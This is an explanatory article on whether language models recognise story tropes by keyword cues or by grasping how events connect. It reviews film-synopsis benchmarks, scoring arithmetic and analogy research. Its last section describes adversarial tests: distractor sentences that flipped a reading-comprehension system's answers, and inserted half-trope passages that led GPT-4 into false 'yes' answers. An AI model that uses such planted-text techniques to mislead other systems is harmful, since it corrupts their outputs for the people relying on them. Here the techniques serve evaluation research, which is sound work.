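# Keyword matching and whole-story understanding when language models classify narratives

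## What recognising a trope requires

Narrative classification is the task of assigning a story or summary to a category: a genre, a moral, a kind of ending, or a recurring plot pattern. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this without special training. Scholars of literature and society use them because they are cheap and can process far more text than human readers can. Some categories depend on one visible thing, such as a beheading, while others depend on what the parts of the story mean together. Assigning a text to the second kind is interpretive classification. A model can answer correctly by working out how the characters, motives and events connect, or by picking up on words that tend to occur in stories of that kind, and a bare "yes" doesn't show which it did.

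*Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films* (Chang, Su and colleagues, 2021) defines the trope Heroic Sacrifice as a character saving others from harm and dying as a result, and illustrates it with a synopsis of *The Dark Knight Rises*. Anyone skimming the synopsis will notice that Batman flies away from the city near the end. To recognise a Heroic Sacrifice, a reader also has to understand that he is carrying a bomb out over the ocean to save the people of Gotham, and that they would otherwise have suffered the explosion that follows. If Batman were merely fleeing and did not know the bomb was aboard, the story would still include the flight, the explosion and his apparent death, but it would not be a Heroic Sacrifice.

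Batman survives in this example, but No Film School's *The Hero's Sacrifice* still lists the film as a good example of the pattern, because Gotham holds a funeral and the legend needs only a symbolic death. If the definition requires the character to die, the label fits what Gotham believes happened but not what the audience finally learns. *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models* (Su, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, which requires the character to choose to give up life or well-being for the greater good or to protect others, but not to die.

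A death is not enough to make a story a Heroic Sacrifice either. Su and colleagues outline a counterexample in which A loves B and dies in an accident in front of B. In such a story, a man might see the woman he loves across a road, step off the kerb towards her, and be killed by a lorry he has not noticed. The story has love, death and a grieving witness, but no sacrifice. If the woman is in the road instead, and the man sees the lorry and runs out to push her clear, the story becomes a Heroic Sacrifice, even though the cast, the setting and most of the vocabulary are the same.

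### Tropes and the people who label them

An older meaning of "trope" is a figure of speech, such as metaphor. In writing about film and fiction, the word means a recurring storytelling pattern that a storyteller can expect the audience to recognise without having everything spelled out. People studied such patterns long before calling them tropes. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, trace part of this history to the folklorist Vladimir Propp, whose *Morphology of the Folktale* described 31 "functions", such as the hero leaving home, that occur in a fixed order. Propp classified an event by its place in the plot, and many tropes also depend on an event's place in the plot.

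Most trope labels in current research come from TV Tropes, a wiki that volunteers have written since 2004. The volunteers describe each trope and collect examples of it from individual works. *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (Gala, Khursheed and colleagues, 2020) gathered about 30,000 tropes and 1.9 million examples from the wiki, covering some 40,000 works of film, television and literature. In the paper's sample of 256 contributors who gave their age and gender, the median age was 20 and 64% were male.

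These origins limit how far the labels can be treated as correct answers. Contributors choose which works to write about and don't have to check a film for every trope, so a missing label may mean only that no one has added it. Chang and colleagues also point out that tropers mostly label a film after watching it, while a model usually reads a synopsis, which may leave out the scene that justified the label. Researchers still use the site because no other collection is close to it in size. *Narrative Structure in Tropes* (2026), a study of the sitcom *Friends*, takes its explanations of tropes from the site.

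Tropes differ in how much connected story they need. Chang and colleagues sort theirs into character traits, interactions between roles, situations and storylines. A Death Glare, one of the tropes in the *Friends* study, is a calm, murderous look with a menacing posture, and one sentence describing the look is usually enough to identify it. In a Brick Joke, a joke set up early gets its punchline unexpectedly much later. No single sentence contains the trope, because the later line is a joke only to someone who remembers the earlier one. A Batman Gambit is a plan that works because everybody does exactly what the planner expected, so a reader has to compare what people did with what the planner foresaw. A model could therefore do very well on Death Glare without understanding the other two.

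### Components, and how they must connect

Many tropes have several components, all of which must be present for the trope to apply. Su and colleagues give three examples. Blatant Lies requires a lie that is obvious. Kick the Dog requires a character to do something evil for no apparent gain. Big Bad requires a bad character who also drives the story forward. The first component of each trope (the lie, the evil act, the bad character) is easy to spot in a text, but establishing the second requires more of the story.

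Checking for each component separately is still not enough, because the components have to involve the same people and the same acts. Suppose a thief in a film shoots a guard to rob a safe and later carries a lost child home, expecting nothing in return. The film contains an evil act and an act done for no gain, but it doesn't contain Kick the Dog, which requires a single act to be both.

The same holds for Heroic Sacrifice. Suppose a soldier volunteers for a dangerous mission to save a village, dies of fever on the way, and never learns that the enemy has withdrawn for unrelated reasons. The story contains choice, noble motive, death and rescue, in the right order and with the right people. But neither the death nor the rescue resulted from the soldier saving anyone. The trope requires a single act, done for the sake of others, that both saves them and causes the character a grave loss.

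### Surface and relational similarity

Psychologists who study analogy have exact terms for this. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) represents what a person knows about a situation as objects and predicates. An attribute is a predicate that takes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation takes two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Attributes and relations among objects are first-order. A higher-order relation takes propositions as its arguments. The most important example is cause, as in CAUSES[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)].

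Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes what people transfer when they hear that the atom is like the solar system. They discard attributes, so they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They try to keep relations, and they prefer those that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. For example, they carry over the sun's being more massive than the planet to the nucleus and electron, because mass is connected to attraction and orbit. They drop the relation that the sun is hotter than the planet, because it isn't connected to the others. Gentner calls a match "mere appearance" when two things share attributes and little else, as when a sunflower looks like the sun.

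The same notation can describe both roadside stories. The accident contains LOVES(man, woman), HITS(lorry, man) and DIES(man). The sacrifice contains all three and adds PUSHES(man, woman), which CAUSES the woman to be safe and CAUSES the man to die. Another relation links the push to the man's intention that she should live. Judging whether a trope applies is close to what Gentner calls an abstraction, a comparison with a pattern that has no concrete objects of its own, such as "the atom is a central force system". The pattern for Heroic Sacrifice contains only roles and the relations between them, without specific characters or objects such as Batman or the lorry.

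Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, built short stories to pull the two kinds of similarity apart. In one, Karla, an old hawk, sees a hunter whose crude arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The researchers then wrote several stories to compare with it, among them these two:

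- A small country, Zerdia, makes the world's smartest computers. Its neighbour Gagrach attacks, but the missiles miss. Zerdia realises that Gagrach wants the computers and offers to sell it some, and Gagrach promises never to attack again.
- An eagle, Zerdia, gives a sportsman some tailfeathers so that he will promise never to attack eagles. One day he attacks anyway and brings her down, and as she falls she sees her own feathers on the bolt.

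The eagle story shares a bird, an archer, feathers and a promise with Karla's, but its causal structure is different, because Karla's gift ends the hostility while the eagle's gift arms the archer. The computer story has the same plot as Karla's but none of the same characters or objects. Later work on language models calls this a far analogy, meaning that the stories share a structure without similar characters, actions and settings. In *ARN*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built a test on the contrast between far analogies and near ones, where the stories also look alike.

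Thirty students at MIT read Karla's story among 31 others. About a week later they read new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They then rated how soundly one could reason from each story to its partner. Structural matches like the computer story averaged 4.40 out of 5 for soundness, and surface matches like the eagle story averaged 2.80. But surface matches brought the original to mind 78% of the time, and structural matches 44%. In a further experiment, participants could pick out the right match by its structure when they had to choose, so they had not simply forgotten the plots.

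Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is an odd task. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, answers with a later experiment by Trench and Minervino, in which people had to argue a case and could draw on popular films they had seen. Seventy per cent used the relevant film when the case resembled it on the surface, and 30% when it did not. So surface cues influence human readers too, at least in what comes to mind. But the students could also use their judgement to overrule the cue once both stories were in front of them, and it is an open question whether language models can do the same.

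### Keyword reliance and overinterpretation

A surface cue is a word, character type, action or fragment that often accompanies a category without making it apply. "Gave his life" is a cue for Heroic Sacrifice, as are a bomb, a farewell and a funeral. Keyword reliance means giving a label because such cues are present, whether or not the required relation holds. The term also covers cues that are not single words. For example, someone who labels every villain a Big Bad is relying on a character type. Overinterpretation means assigning a meaning or category that the text as a whole does not support.

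Su and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, relied heavily on keywords and patterns to identify tropes. They also describe a tendency to overinterpret and to take fragments out of context. Keyword reliance is a way of reaching an answer, and it produces overinterpretation, a fault in the answer itself, when the cues are present but the relation is missing, as in the roadside accident.

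Keyword matching gives a correct answer when the relation happens to be there, so nobody notices the problem. It can also miss a trope that the story does contain. Chang and colleagues remark that films usually handle the trope Would Hurt a Child indirectly because the subject is so dark, so a reader who waits for explicit words will answer "no".

Overinterpretation can have causes other than keyword reliance. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will overinterpret constantly, whatever the cues. A reader who does attend to structure can also supply too much of it. Told that a man stepped in front of a lorry near the woman he loved, such a reader concludes that he must have meant to save her. The resulting relational structure is complete and fits the trope, but the reader has made up the motive. A wrong "yes" is therefore weak evidence of keyword reliance until an experimenter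 has varied the cues and the relations separately.

All readers infer more than a text states, and doing so can be reasonable. Chang and colleagues let their human annotators mark a trope as "similar" when a synopsis did not show it but common sense made it likely. For example, a knife fight might suggest a beheading that the synopsis had left out. The line between reasonable inference and overinterpretation is partly a matter of judgement, and careful readers will disagree about some tropes.

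### Counting right and wrong answers

Most experiments in this field report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that the reader finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. All three depend on the base rate, the share of cases in which the label truly applies. The base rate is small for film tropes. The average trope applied to about 8% of the synopses that Chang and colleagues collected.

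In a hypothetical set of 100 synopses, 8 contain a Heroic Sacrifice. A crude reader says "yes" whenever a main character dies, which happens in 20 synopses, 6 of which contain a real sacrifice. The table compares this reader with one who always says "yes" and one who never does.

| Rule for saying "yes" | "Yes" answers | Of these, right | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of all answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
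| A main character dies | 20 | 6 | 30% | 75% | 43% | 84% |
| Always | 100 | 8 | 8% | 100% | 15% | 8% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The reader who never finds a sacrifice gets the most answers right, which is why researchers seldom rely on plain accuracy for rare labels. The reader who always says "yes" has a precision equal to the base rate. Su and colleagues tested LLaMa-2, an open model from Meta, and found that it answered "yes" almost every time. They measured a precision of 8.44%, a recall of 97.72% and an F1 of 15.54%. The recall is high only because the model said "yes" so often.

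### Why a shortcut can score well

The crude reader's F1 score of 43% depends on the synopses as much as on the reader. Suppose the same rule is applied to 100 war films, 20 of which contain a Heroic Sacrifice. A main character dies in 22 of the films, and 18 of those deaths are sacrifices. Precision is now 82% and recall 90%, which doubles F1 to 86% even though the reader understands no more than before.

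Shortcuts like this often work on ordinary text. Gentner observes that surface and relational similarity tend to go together in everyday life, so a match on appearances often brings a useful structural match. Storytellers also have reason to supply cues, since they want the audience to notice the sacrifice. Chang and colleagues turned to tropes partly because earlier film tasks were too easy to solve with shortcuts. A few keywords could settle tags such as "murder" or "romantic", and other researchers had shown that a system could answer questions in MovieQA, a test of film comprehension, without the film's content. Tropes are harder to guess, but cues and relations may still occur together so often in real synopses that a score can't show whether a system used a shortcut or understood the story.

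The same problem appeared earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned to treat shared words as a sign that it does. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which credits the finding to McCoy and colleagues (2019), gives the example that "The judge and the president advised the scientist" does not imply that the scientist advised the judge. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that after ordinary training BERT, a language model from 2018, was about 10% accurate on pairs with this kind of misleading overlap, compared with more than 97% on pairs where the second sentence did follow.

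## Scores on labelling tropes in film synopses

### The TiMoS dataset

Much of the evidence on whether models can recognise tropes comes from one dataset, TiMoS (Tropes in Movie Synopses), which Chang and colleagues released in 2021. It pairs 5,623 plot synopses from IMDb and Wikipedia with labels from TV Tropes, assigned by volunteers who had mostly watched the films. Half of the synopses have fewer than about 40 sentences, but the longest has 15,099 words. The researchers began with the 144 most frequent tropes and dropped 49 that can't be identified from a synopsis, such as Soundtrack Dissonance, which depends on the music.

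The remaining 95 tropes fall into four groups. Character traits include Even Evil Has Standards, in which a villain refuses to go beyond a certain limit. Role interactions include Pet the Dog, in which a villain does something kind. Situations range from Cool Car to Black Comedy. Storyline tropes include Chekhov's Gun, an object that seems unimportant at first and matters later. A system reads a synopsis and decides whether each trope applies. It can learn from 4,059 labelled synopses, and the researchers score it on 849 others.

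After training on these synopses, BERT reached an F1 of 23.97%, and the researchers' own system, MulCom, reached 25.00%. MulCom has three parts. One processes single words, another processes sentences, and the third builds a graph in which characters are points and a line joins any two mentioned in the same sentence. MulCom learns how much weight to give each part for each trope. The graph was meant to capture relations, but by itself it scored 23.53%, slightly less than BERT. It records which characters appear together, but not what they did to each other or why.

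Chang and colleagues also looked at which words MulCom weighted most heavily. For Impaled with Extreme Prejudice, these included "scalpel", "kill" and "revenge". For Your Cheating Heart, a trope about infidelity, they included "suicide", "murder" and "drunk", which are surface cues because none of them describes infidelity. Such weights are only a rough guide to what produced an answer, but these are consistent with MulCom having learned what kind of film tends to contain adultery.

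### What people scored

Chang and colleagues gave human annotators 40 synopses to check that the texts contained enough information to identify tropes. Each synopsis came with 10 candidate tropes, some of which applied and some of which did not. The annotators could choose "match" for clear evidence of a trope, "similar", or "none" for no sign of it. The researchers then scored the answers against TV Tropes, and scored MulCom on the same synopsis-trope pairs.

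| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, counting only "match" as "yes" | 56.25% | 44.63% | 49.77% |
| People, counting "match" and "similar" as "yes" | 65.77% | 63.98% | 64.87% |
| MulCom | 35.98% | 22.23% | 27.48% |

Later papers quote 64.87% as human performance, but that figure includes educated guesses. When only clear evidence counted, people found fewer than half of the tropes that TV Tropes lists for these films, and more than four in ten of their "match" answers disagreed with the site. A careful human reader would therefore still make many of the apparent errors seen on this dataset.

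Chang and colleagues write that people scored 2.93 times as high as MulCom, but the scores are 64.87 and 27.48, a ratio of about 2.4. If the human percentages pool all 400 judgements, then counting "similar" as "yes" adds about 18 "yes" answers for every 100 true cases, but about 19 correct ones, which is impossible. Perhaps the researchers averaged over films or annotators instead.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 400 pairs were true cases, and a sample with more of them would raise precision for both people and MulCom. MulCom's score was only slightly higher on these pairs than on the full test set, which suggests that the mix was not very different. But if about a tenth of the pairs were true, human recall was measured on about 40 cases. People clearly did better than MulCom on these films, but it is much less certain how well they would do on all 849.

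### What guessing scores

Whether an F1 of 25% is poor depends on what random guessing would score. Suppose a share *p* of cases are true, and a guesser says "yes" at random with probability *q*. On average, a share *p* of the guesser's "yes" answers will be right, so precision is *p*. The guesser will find a share *q* of the true cases, so recall is *q*. F1 is then 2*pq* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

With a base rate of 8%, guessing by coin flip gives an F1 of 2 × 0.08 × 0.5 ÷ 0.58, or 13.8%, close to the 13.97% that Chang and colleagues report for random guessing. Always answering "yes" gives 2 × 0.08 ÷ 1.08, or 14.8%. The 849 films and 95 tropes make 80,655 pairs, of which about 6,450 are true. Coin flips would label about half of these as true, along with some 37,000 false pairs.

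The floor on this test is about 14 or 15%, and the best systems of 2021 scored roughly 10 points higher. LLaMa-2, which answered "yes" almost every time, scored barely above the floor.

### GPT-4 on the same test

Su and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and LLaMa-2 in 2024. These models are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. In one setup, the model received a synopsis with the full list of tropes, picked those that applied and wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 15.33% and ChatGPT 13.19%. In the other, called trope-wise querying, the model answered "yes" or "no" for one trope at a time, which took 95 questions per film. GPT-4's F1 rose to 27.1%, with a precision of 19.5% and a recall of 44.38%. That put it ahead of MulCom, although GPT-4 had no training on the labelled synopses.

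The paper lists GPT-4's recall with the full list as 15.33%, the same as its F1. This can't be right, because a precision of 22.80% and an F1 of 15.33% imply a recall of about 11.5%. The table uses the corrected figure and shows what each score means for an average film, in which 7.6 of the 95 tropes apply.

| Method | "Yes" answers per film | Of these, right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
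| Coin flip | 47.5 | 3.8 | 8% | 50% | 13.8% |
| Always "yes" | 95 | 7.6 | 8% | 100% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4, full list at once | 3.8 | 0.9 | 22.8% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4, one trope at a time | 17.3 | 3.4 | 19.5% | 44.4% | 27.1% |

With the full list, GPT-4 named about four tropes per film, and nearly a quarter of them were right, almost three times the base rate. Su and colleagues describe this result as no better than random guessing, which is true of the F1 score but misleading about the model. A guesser who said "yes" as rarely as GPT-4 did would have an F1 of about 5%. GPT-4's answers therefore reflected something about the films, though they left out most of the tropes.

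They suggest that separate questions helped because the models could not handle many different concepts at once. That may be part of the explanation, but much of the benefit came from the models answering "yes" more often. GPT-4 did so more than four times as often, and its precision fell slightly. GPT-4 also wrote out its reasoning with the full list but not with the single questions, so the comparison changes two things at once. ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning under both arrangements, and its F1 rose from 13.19% to 20.25%, so separate questions do seem to help. But its precision fell from 24.60% to 11.8%, while its recall rose from 9.01% to 71.24%.

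The prompt may have encouraged this by asking whether the trope was "related to the article", which is looser than asking whether the trope occurs in it. A man who dies in front of the woman he loves is related to Heroic Sacrifice in an obvious sense, even if he sacrificed nothing. Some of GPT-4's 14 wrong answers per film may be reasonable answers to the question as worded, and others may be tropes that do occur in the film but that no volunteer had listed yet.

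Su and colleagues report a human score of 64.87% beside GPT-4's results, but the human annotators judged 400 selected pairs, while GPT-4 judged the whole test set. Only MulCom was scored on both, and its scores were similar. So GPT-4 would probably have trailed the annotators on their 40 films too, but by an unknown margin.

### Common and rare tropes

The 95 tropes differ widely in how often they occur, which an average score does not show. The rarest applies to 3.63% of the test films and the most common to 34.06%. A classifier that always answers "yes" would get an F1 of 7% on the rarest and 51% on the most common.

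The difference persists for a reader with some skill. A reader who finds half of the films that contain a trope and wrongly says "yes" to a tenth of the others would have an F1 of 59% on the most common trope but 24% on the rarest. So few films contain the rarest trope that most of the reader's "yes" answers would be wrong. Ranking tropes by F1 therefore partly ranks them by how common they are.

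How common a trope is affects its score, and therefore which tropes Chang and colleagues listed as easy for the 2021 models. Chekhov's Gun scored highest, at 38.58%, followed by Oh, Crap!, the moment when a character realises that disaster is coming. A model that always answered "yes" would get the same score as the Chekhov's Gun result on any trope that applied to 24% of films. The researchers suggest that Chekhov's Gun and Foreshadowing were easy because the models had enough examples to learn from. The rarest trope occurs in only about 31 test films, so finding one more of them raises recall by three points. Such small numbers may partly explain why GPT-4 did worse than the weaker ChatGPT on 23 of the 95 tropes.

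### Single scenes and whole plots

Su and colleagues argue that GPT-4 scored well on tropes that appear in a single scene or a distinct action, and badly on tropes that require a reader to connect different parts of the plot. If they are right, the scores would be good evidence that the model relies on keywords. The table lists GPT-4's five best and five worst tropes. Its last column is a rough judgement about how people write synopses.

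| Trope | F1 | What a reader must find | Would a synopsis mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downer Ending | 55.44% | A bleak conclusion | Almost always |
| Driven to Suicide | 47.72% | A suicide and what led to it | Almost always |
| Off with His Head! | 46.51% | A beheading | Usually |
| Eye Scream | 45.45% | An injury to an eye | Often |
| Abusive Parents | 45.45% | Cruelty by a parent | Usually |
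| Big "NO!" | 9.52% | One long shout | Rarely |
| Stealth Pun | 8.51% | A pun that nobody spells out | Rarely |
| Precision F-Strike | 8.33% | One well-timed swear word | Rarely |
| Jerkass Has a Point | 6.90% | A valid argument from an unpleasant character | Seldom |
| Chekhov's Gunman | 6.56% | A minor character who later proves important | Only the later part |

The comparison of Driven to Suicide with Chekhov's Gunman supports their reading. Big "NO!" and Precision F-Strike do not, because the first is a single shout and the second a single word. ChatGPT scored only 10.2% on Groin Attack, a single blow, but 40.0% on Chekhov's Gun, which by definition connects an early scene to a late one. GPT-4 scored highest on Downer Ending, which depends on how the whole story turns out, although the last few sentences of a synopsis often reveal it.

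These scores track whether a synopsis would mention the evidence for a trope more closely than they track how much of the plot the trope spans. Someone summarising a two-hour film in 40 sentences will include the suicide and leave out the shout, and a model can't detect a shout that isn't in the text, however well it understands the story. Omission may lower scores even for Chekhov's Gunman, which needs a character who seems insignificant at first. A summariser knows how the film ends and will either skip such a character early on or introduce them as someone who matters. The same habit could raise scores for Chekhov's Gun, since a summariser who mentions a pocket watch probably does so because it will be important.

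Comparing two systems on the same trope avoids some of these problems, because the base rate and the synopses are the same for both. Su and colleagues compared GPT-4 with MulCom in this way. GPT-4 did better on The Alcoholic, Cool Car and Off with His Head!, and worse on Brick Joke, Hypocritical Humor and Chekhov's Gunman. This pattern is their best evidence that GPT-4 had difficulty connecting scenes.

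But MulCom had a different kind of advantage, because it had learned from thousands of labelled synopses. Chang and colleagues found that, in this data, Hypocritical Humor often occurs in the same films as Stealth Pun and Comically Missing the Point. A trained system can therefore assign Hypocritical Humor to a synopsis because it reads like a comedy, without detecting any hypocrisy. GPT-4 might have scored lower because it failed to connect the scenes, or only because it lacked MulCom's shortcut. To find out, someone would have to mark which synopses contain the evidence for each trope and score the models on those alone.

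### Tropes in video

Another way to restore missing evidence is to give the model images from the film. *Investigating Video Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Tropes in Movies* (Su, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used 684 films from TiMoS with the same 95 tropes and labels, but gave models still frames instead of a synopsis. About 12% of the film-trope pairs are true, and random guessing had an F1 of 19.54%, higher than in TiMoS. Google's Gemini 1.5, using 120 frames per film, reached 40.74%. One version of a smaller system, SeViLA, found 96.71% of the true cases, but its F1 was 21.90%, the same as always answering "yes".

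The results by category don't support the claim that plot-spanning tropes are harder. Gemini scored highest on storyline tropes, at 45.11%, against 38.55% to 40.45% on the other three groups. Random guessing also scored highest on storylines, because they are more common, and Gemini beat it by 19 to 22 points in every group. However, 120 frames sampled from a feature film are about a minute apart, and a model may recognise a well-known film from its frames and recall the plot from training.

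Su, Chao and colleagues also improved an existing system that writes small programs to query the video. With subtitles, the original system scored 24.39% on a subset of 50 films. Adding face recognition, which helped it keep track of the characters, raised this to 32.79%. Also checking the film against each part of a trope's definition raised it to 39.64%. The gains suggest that the original system was losing points on who did what and on whether every part of the trope was present, both of which a keyword matcher ignores.

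### Characters in screenplays

*Chatter* (Baruah and Narayanan, 2024) uses full screenplays, which average about 25,000 words and include the shouts and swearing that synopses leave out. The task is to decide whether a given character portrays a given trope. The full dataset has 88,124 character-trope pairs, labelled using TV Tropes. For the test set, three people rated each pair from a selection of recent films, and the researchers kept 1,061 pairs on which the raters leaned clearly one way. The TV Tropes labels agreed with these ratings 80.6% of the time, which gives some idea of how much error a model's score on such labels may contain.

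About half of the test pairs are true, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 69%, and the scores aren't comparable with those from TiMoS. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 80.3% when it read the parts of the script that involved the character. But Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 80.7% without the script, using only the character's name, the film titles and the trope's definition. When it was given the full script with random codes in place of the characters' names, its score fell to 69.3%. Baruah and Narayanan conclude that the models had probably seen TV Tropes during training.

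Besides matching cues and following the story, a model can label a trope correctly by recognising the film and using what its training data said about it. TiMoS synopses keep the characters' names, so a film whose synopsis mentions Batman and Gotham is easy to identify. Some of GPT-4's correct answers may have come from training data in this way, in which case its score of 27.1% overstates how well it can label tropes from the synopsis alone.

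Newer models can also answer some questions about films they have not been shown. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 older films and gave them to three models with only each film's title and year. Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 each answered 38% to 41% correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers then removed questions until the models' average accuracy without the film fell to about chance, a precaution nobody took with TiMoS.

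### Tropes in social media posts

Missing evidence and remembered plots matter much less for short posts, where the annotator and the model read the same few lines. In *Automated Detection of Tropes In Short Texts* (2025), Flaccavento, Peskine and colleagues labelled about 3,300 tweets on vaccines and immigration with nine tropes of argument. For example, Natural Is Better covers claims that natural remedies beat artificial ones, and Defend the Weak covers appeals to harm done to children or other vulnerable people. CovidBert, a version of BERT with extra training on tweets about Covid, learned from the labelled examples and averaged an F1 of 65% across the tropes. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which were given only the tropes' definitions, averaged 32% and 23%. The researchers note that both tended to assign tropes to tweets that had none.

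CovidBert scored highest by a wide margin, and it also shows some of the clearest signs of keyword reliance in this literature. When Flaccavento and colleagues read its false alarms, "immunity" seemed to trigger Natural Is Better, "forced" seemed to trigger Liberty, Freedom, and "kids" or "children" seemed to trigger Defend the Weak. They were interpreting a handful of examples, but their tests across topics also suggest keyword reliance. Defend the Weak occurs in both the immigration and the vaccine tweets, with the same definition but different vocabulary. A model trained only on immigration tweets scored 77% on that trope in immigration tweets and 8% in vaccine tweets. One trained only on vaccine tweets scored 55% in vaccine tweets and 11% in immigration tweets.

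### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of TiMoS on models from 2025 or 2026, so its scores don't directly measure what current systems can do. The *Friends* study, *Narrative Structure in Tropes*, describes automatic detection as still challenging and relies on TV Tropes labels for that reason. It did use models for the easier task of finding lines of dialogue that matched a trope already on the site's list for the episode. In a check of 50 tropes, a GPT-4-class model chose suitable lines for 45, Gemini for 35 and LLaMA for 32. A model that can find matching lines when told which trope is present might still fail to detect the trope by itself.

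Recent work on folklore reports better results. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5-Preview can effectively detect recurring motifs in versions of Cinderella. In *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, Alyami and Finlayson (2026) marked 2,670 passages that express 200 motifs, and a Llama 3 model they trained on such examples found them with an F1 of 85%. But motifs are often more concrete than tropes. One entry in their source index is "Viper". The index lists 12 pages for it, while a keyword search with a manual check found at least 175 places. Other motifs, such as "Clothes make the man", require interpretation, and a single average over all 200 doesn't show how well the model did on each kind.

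The closest 2026 test of film understanding, by Bamman and colleagues, covers plot, the order of events, symbolism and what each character knows. The best system answered 61.1% of the questions correctly with the films available. People who had not written the questions watched ten of the films and answered 82.0% correctly.

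## Experiments that plant misleading details in stories

Cues and relations usually occur together in real synopses, but an experimenter can separate them by adding a cue to a story that lacks the relation. If a model then reports the trope, the cue probably caused the error, as long as the model would have answered "no" without it and the added text did not supply the missing relation.

### The 2017 attack on reading comprehension

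The method comes from research on question answering. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question by copying a few words from it. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". They then added a final sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and BiDAF's answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

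A program drafted the misleading sentences from the questions. It replaced some of a question's words with antonyms or with similar names and numbers, made up a false answer of the same kind as the true one, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other crowdworkers removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. The remaining sentences shared many words with the question but were about something else.

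Sixteen systems averaged an F1 of 75.4% on the original paragraphs and 36.4% on the altered ones. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. However, for each question, Jia and Liang had added whichever of up to five sentences lowered the system's score most. When they chose the added sentence at random instead, the systems averaged about 47%, while people's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

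The researchers also checked that the added sentences did not answer the questions and that they had caused the errors. They read 100 of BiDAF's new mistakes and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as a correct answer. When any of their four main systems switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in only 27.3% of their new errors, so most of those errors were ordinary mistakes.

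Training on such examples helped less than it first seemed. A retrained version of BiDAF scored 70.4% on the altered paragraphs, up from 34.8%. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, it scored only 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the false names used in training.

### Inserting half a trope

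Su and colleagues adapted this idea to tropes in 2024. They describe the earlier attack as inserting a random sentence from another article, which leaves out how closely Jia and Liang modelled each sentence on the question. Their own experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a trope with two components, such as Blatant Lies.
2. Find a passage in another film's synopsis that shows only one of the components, such as a lie that isn't obvious.
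3. Copy the passage into a synopsis that does not contain the trope.
4. Ask GPT-4 about the trope. The trope is still incomplete, so the right answer is still "no", and every "yes" counts as a success for the attack.

They did this for three tropes, using 30 synopses. GPT-4 answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought).

| Trope | What the passage shows | What it should leave out | "Yes" without chain of thought | "Yes" with chain of thought |
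|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant Lies | A lie | That the lie is obvious | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Kick the Dog | An evil act | That nobody gains from it | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Big Bad | A bad character | That the character drives the story | 22 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Su and colleagues base their conclusion about keyword reliance on these results, and add that chain of thought makes GPT-4 easier to mislead. They do not report several checks needed to support the inference.

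The reported results don't include GPT-4's answers from before the passages were inserted. If GPT-4 had already reported a Big Bad in 18 of the 30 synopses, the passage would have added only four. On the full test, GPT-4 answered "yes" to about 18% of questions about single tropes, a rate that would give five or six out of 30 synopses. The counts in the table are far higher, so the passages probably had some effect. But GPT-4 may have said "yes" to these three tropes unusually often anyway, since plenty of films have a cruel villain. Some of the 30 synopses may also have already contained the trope, if the researchers chose them only because TV Tropes didn't list it for those films.

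The experiment also lacked a neutral insertion for comparison. A passage from another film introduces unfamiliar characters mid-plot, and that disruption might change some answers regardless of the passage's topic. Inserting a neutral passage, such as one about a picnic, would have shown how many answers change because of the disruption alone.

The researchers also don't report asking anyone whether the altered synopses still lacked the trope. The passages they print as examples suggest that some now contained it. They define Kick the Dog as an evil act for no apparent gain. In the passage for that trope, a man called Glen shoves Kate to the ground during an argument, and Rusty punches him and flees with her. Glen gains nothing from the shove, so a reader could reasonably say it fits the definition. In the passage for Big Bad, an oil magnate plans to tear down the Muppet Studios and drill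 for oil. Walter finds out and tells two friends, and the three go looking for Kermit the Frog. The magnate doesn't belong to the film being summarized, so he can't drive the rest of its plot, but within the passage his plan prompts the heroes to act.

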